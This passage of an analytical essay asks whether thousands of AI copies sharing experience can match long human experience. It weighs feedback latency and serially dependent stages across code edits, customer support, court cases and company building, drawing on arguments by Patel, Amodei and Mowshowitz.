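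Releasing a model earlier could matter more than running more copies of it. Patel notes that Anthropic used its model Mythos internally for four months before releasing it in June 2026. If models learned mainly from customers, a rival that released its model four months earlier could complete about four rounds of feedback in that time, assuming each outcome took 30 days. Anthropic could later run more copies than the rival, but it would still have to wait for its own outcomes.

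### The speed of the outside world

The fourth premise, that a large volume of experience can replace years of it, is the weakest. Patel's list of slow work that copies can't replay includes businesses, lawsuits, elections and profitable trading.

In some of this work, extra copies can't supply many more trials. The United States holds one presidential election every four years. If both sides in every lawsuit use the same model, it will lose as often as it wins, however skilled it becomes. When thousands of copies adopt a profitable trading strategy, their trades move prices, so the strategy may stop working before they have finished learning it.

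Amodei lists the speed of the outside world as one limit on what a very intelligent AI could achieve. Cells grow at their own pace, animal experiments can take months and human trials can take years. Because scientists often need the result of one experiment to design the next, he thinks a project such as developing a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten. That minimum is the serial depth (the number of experiments that must run one after another) multiplied by the latency (the time each one takes).

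Amodei imagines millions of copies that each think 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. If a project takes six months of thinking followed by six months of waiting, thinking 100 times as fast cuts it from a year to six months and two days. Further increases in speed could save at most those two days.

But Amodei also thinks much of science depends less on waiting than it seems to. He believes many of the most important discoveries in biology, perhaps most, are independent of each other, so researchers could pursue them in parallel and make them at least ten times as often. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize it could edit genes in general. If they mostly lacked the idea, a large group of capable researchers might have found it much sooner. AI might also find faster experiments,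 such as tests on cells that could replace tests on live animals.

Mowshowitz doubts that long tasks need long waits for feedback. Patel's example was a small company's tax return, which a model would work on for hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. Mowshowitz replies that an accountant can check each part separately, and that a model can train on those parts with clear feedback.

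His reply works well for taxes, because correct parts generally add up to a correct return. The parts of a new company are harder to judge separately. The business plan, staff and product can each pass inspection, and the company can still fail. As with any proxy, only finished cases can show whether passing these checks predicts success.

### One worker with 10,000 years of experience

A worker who did a job for 10,000 years without forgetting anything would have as much total experience as a team of 10,000 people who each did the job for one year and shared everything they learned. But the worker and the team would know different things. The table assumes 250 working days a year.

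| | One worker, 10,000 years | 10,000 workers, one year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with results after a day | 2.5 million, one after another | 2.5 million, in 250 rounds |
| Tasks with results after a year | 10,000, one after another | 10,000, in one round |
| Tasks with results after three years | about 3,300 | none |
| Problems that strike one workplace in 1,000 each year | about 10 | about 10 |
| Recessions, if one comes every ten years | about 1,000 | probably none |
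| Workplaces known under this year's conditions | 1 | 10,000 |

The old worker knows how decisions turn out in the long run, such as which cheap contracts lead to disputes 12 years later. The team can't know this from its own work, however freely its members talk. The old worker could also use each year's results to choose what to try the next year, while the team has only just received its first yearly results.

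The team knows far more about the present. Half its members can try a new method while the other half keep the old one, so a good or bad year affects both groups. When the old worker changes methods, the economy and the customers may change at the same time, making it hard to tell what caused any difference in results. Much of what the old worker learned in the first 9,900 years is probably out of date.

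A human expert has perhaps 30 years of experience. If results arrive daily, a team of 10,000 AI copies should overtake that expert within a year on skills that transfer between workplaces, provided the copies learn about as well from each result as a person does. If results take a year, the team's advantage depends on the problem. It is large when the job is to choose the best of a few known methods, because the standard error of a 50% success rate is about 9 percentage points after 30 trials and half a point after 10,000. But when each stage of a problem can start only after the previous one succeeds, the expert may have worked through 30 stages, while after a year the team has seen the result of only the first.

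By reading what human experts have written, the copies can gain some of an experienced worker's knowledge without waiting for feedback. But they can't read about methods nobody has tried or results nobody recorded, and they would have to wait as long as anyone else to learn about those.

### Four kinds of work compared

The entries below are rough estimates, except Cursor's figures for the volume of code edits and the speed of users' feedback on them.

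| Work | Latency | Trials available | Stages that depend on one another | Usable proxies | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code edits | Seconds to an hour; months for design flaws | 400 million a day | Few, and copies can usually retry | Software tests, edits kept | Volume, for rare problems |
| Customer support | Minutes to days; a year for customer loyalty | About a million a day in a large fleet | One to three | Problem solved, repeat complaints | Volume; waiting for loyalty |
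| Court cases | One to three years, longer with appeals | Thousands a year of one type | About five, from first filing to appeal | Early rulings, settlement offers | Waiting |
| Building a company | Five to ten years; about a year per product | Hundreds to thousands a year | Five to ten or more | Early sales, repeat customers | Waiting |

Even unusual code-edit requests soon add up. If a programming language accounts for one request in 100,000, a system that handles 400 million requests a day gets 4,000 examples of it daily. The wait for feedback becomes the main limit only when the operator wants to know whether the code will still be easy to change a year later.

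In customer support, a fleet of AI copies could discover a fault in a new product the day it goes on sale and have a fix ready for every copy by the next morning. But it would take a year to learn whether a friendlier style keeps customers for a year. Pooling would not help with a shop's own refund rules, because the copies that work there can read them at once and conversations at other shops would not reveal them.

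Suppose a law firm lets AI copies handle 1,000 similar contract disputes at a time, and each dispute takes two years. After ten years, the copies have finished 5,000 cases in five rounds. That could be enough to choose among a few known strategies, if the law did not change much. Published judgments would give the copies a head start, but settlements are often confidential, and the records contain only the arguments that lawyers chose to make.

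Building a company involves many stages and long waits, and extra copies alone don't make the later stages arrive sooner. Money also limits the number of trials, and 10,000 new companies with the same idea would compete for the same customers, so their results would be weak evidence of how one such company would do alone. Experience from thousands of other companies could help the copies make better choices at each stage, but they couldn't test the last stage in their own market until they reached it.

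Most jobs include some tasks with fast feedback and some with slow feedback. A lawyer writes letters that a colleague can check within an hour and also advises clients on disputes that last for years. A merged model could become excellent at drafting in every branch of law while its advice on which cases to take to court still rested mostly on what human lawyers had recorded.
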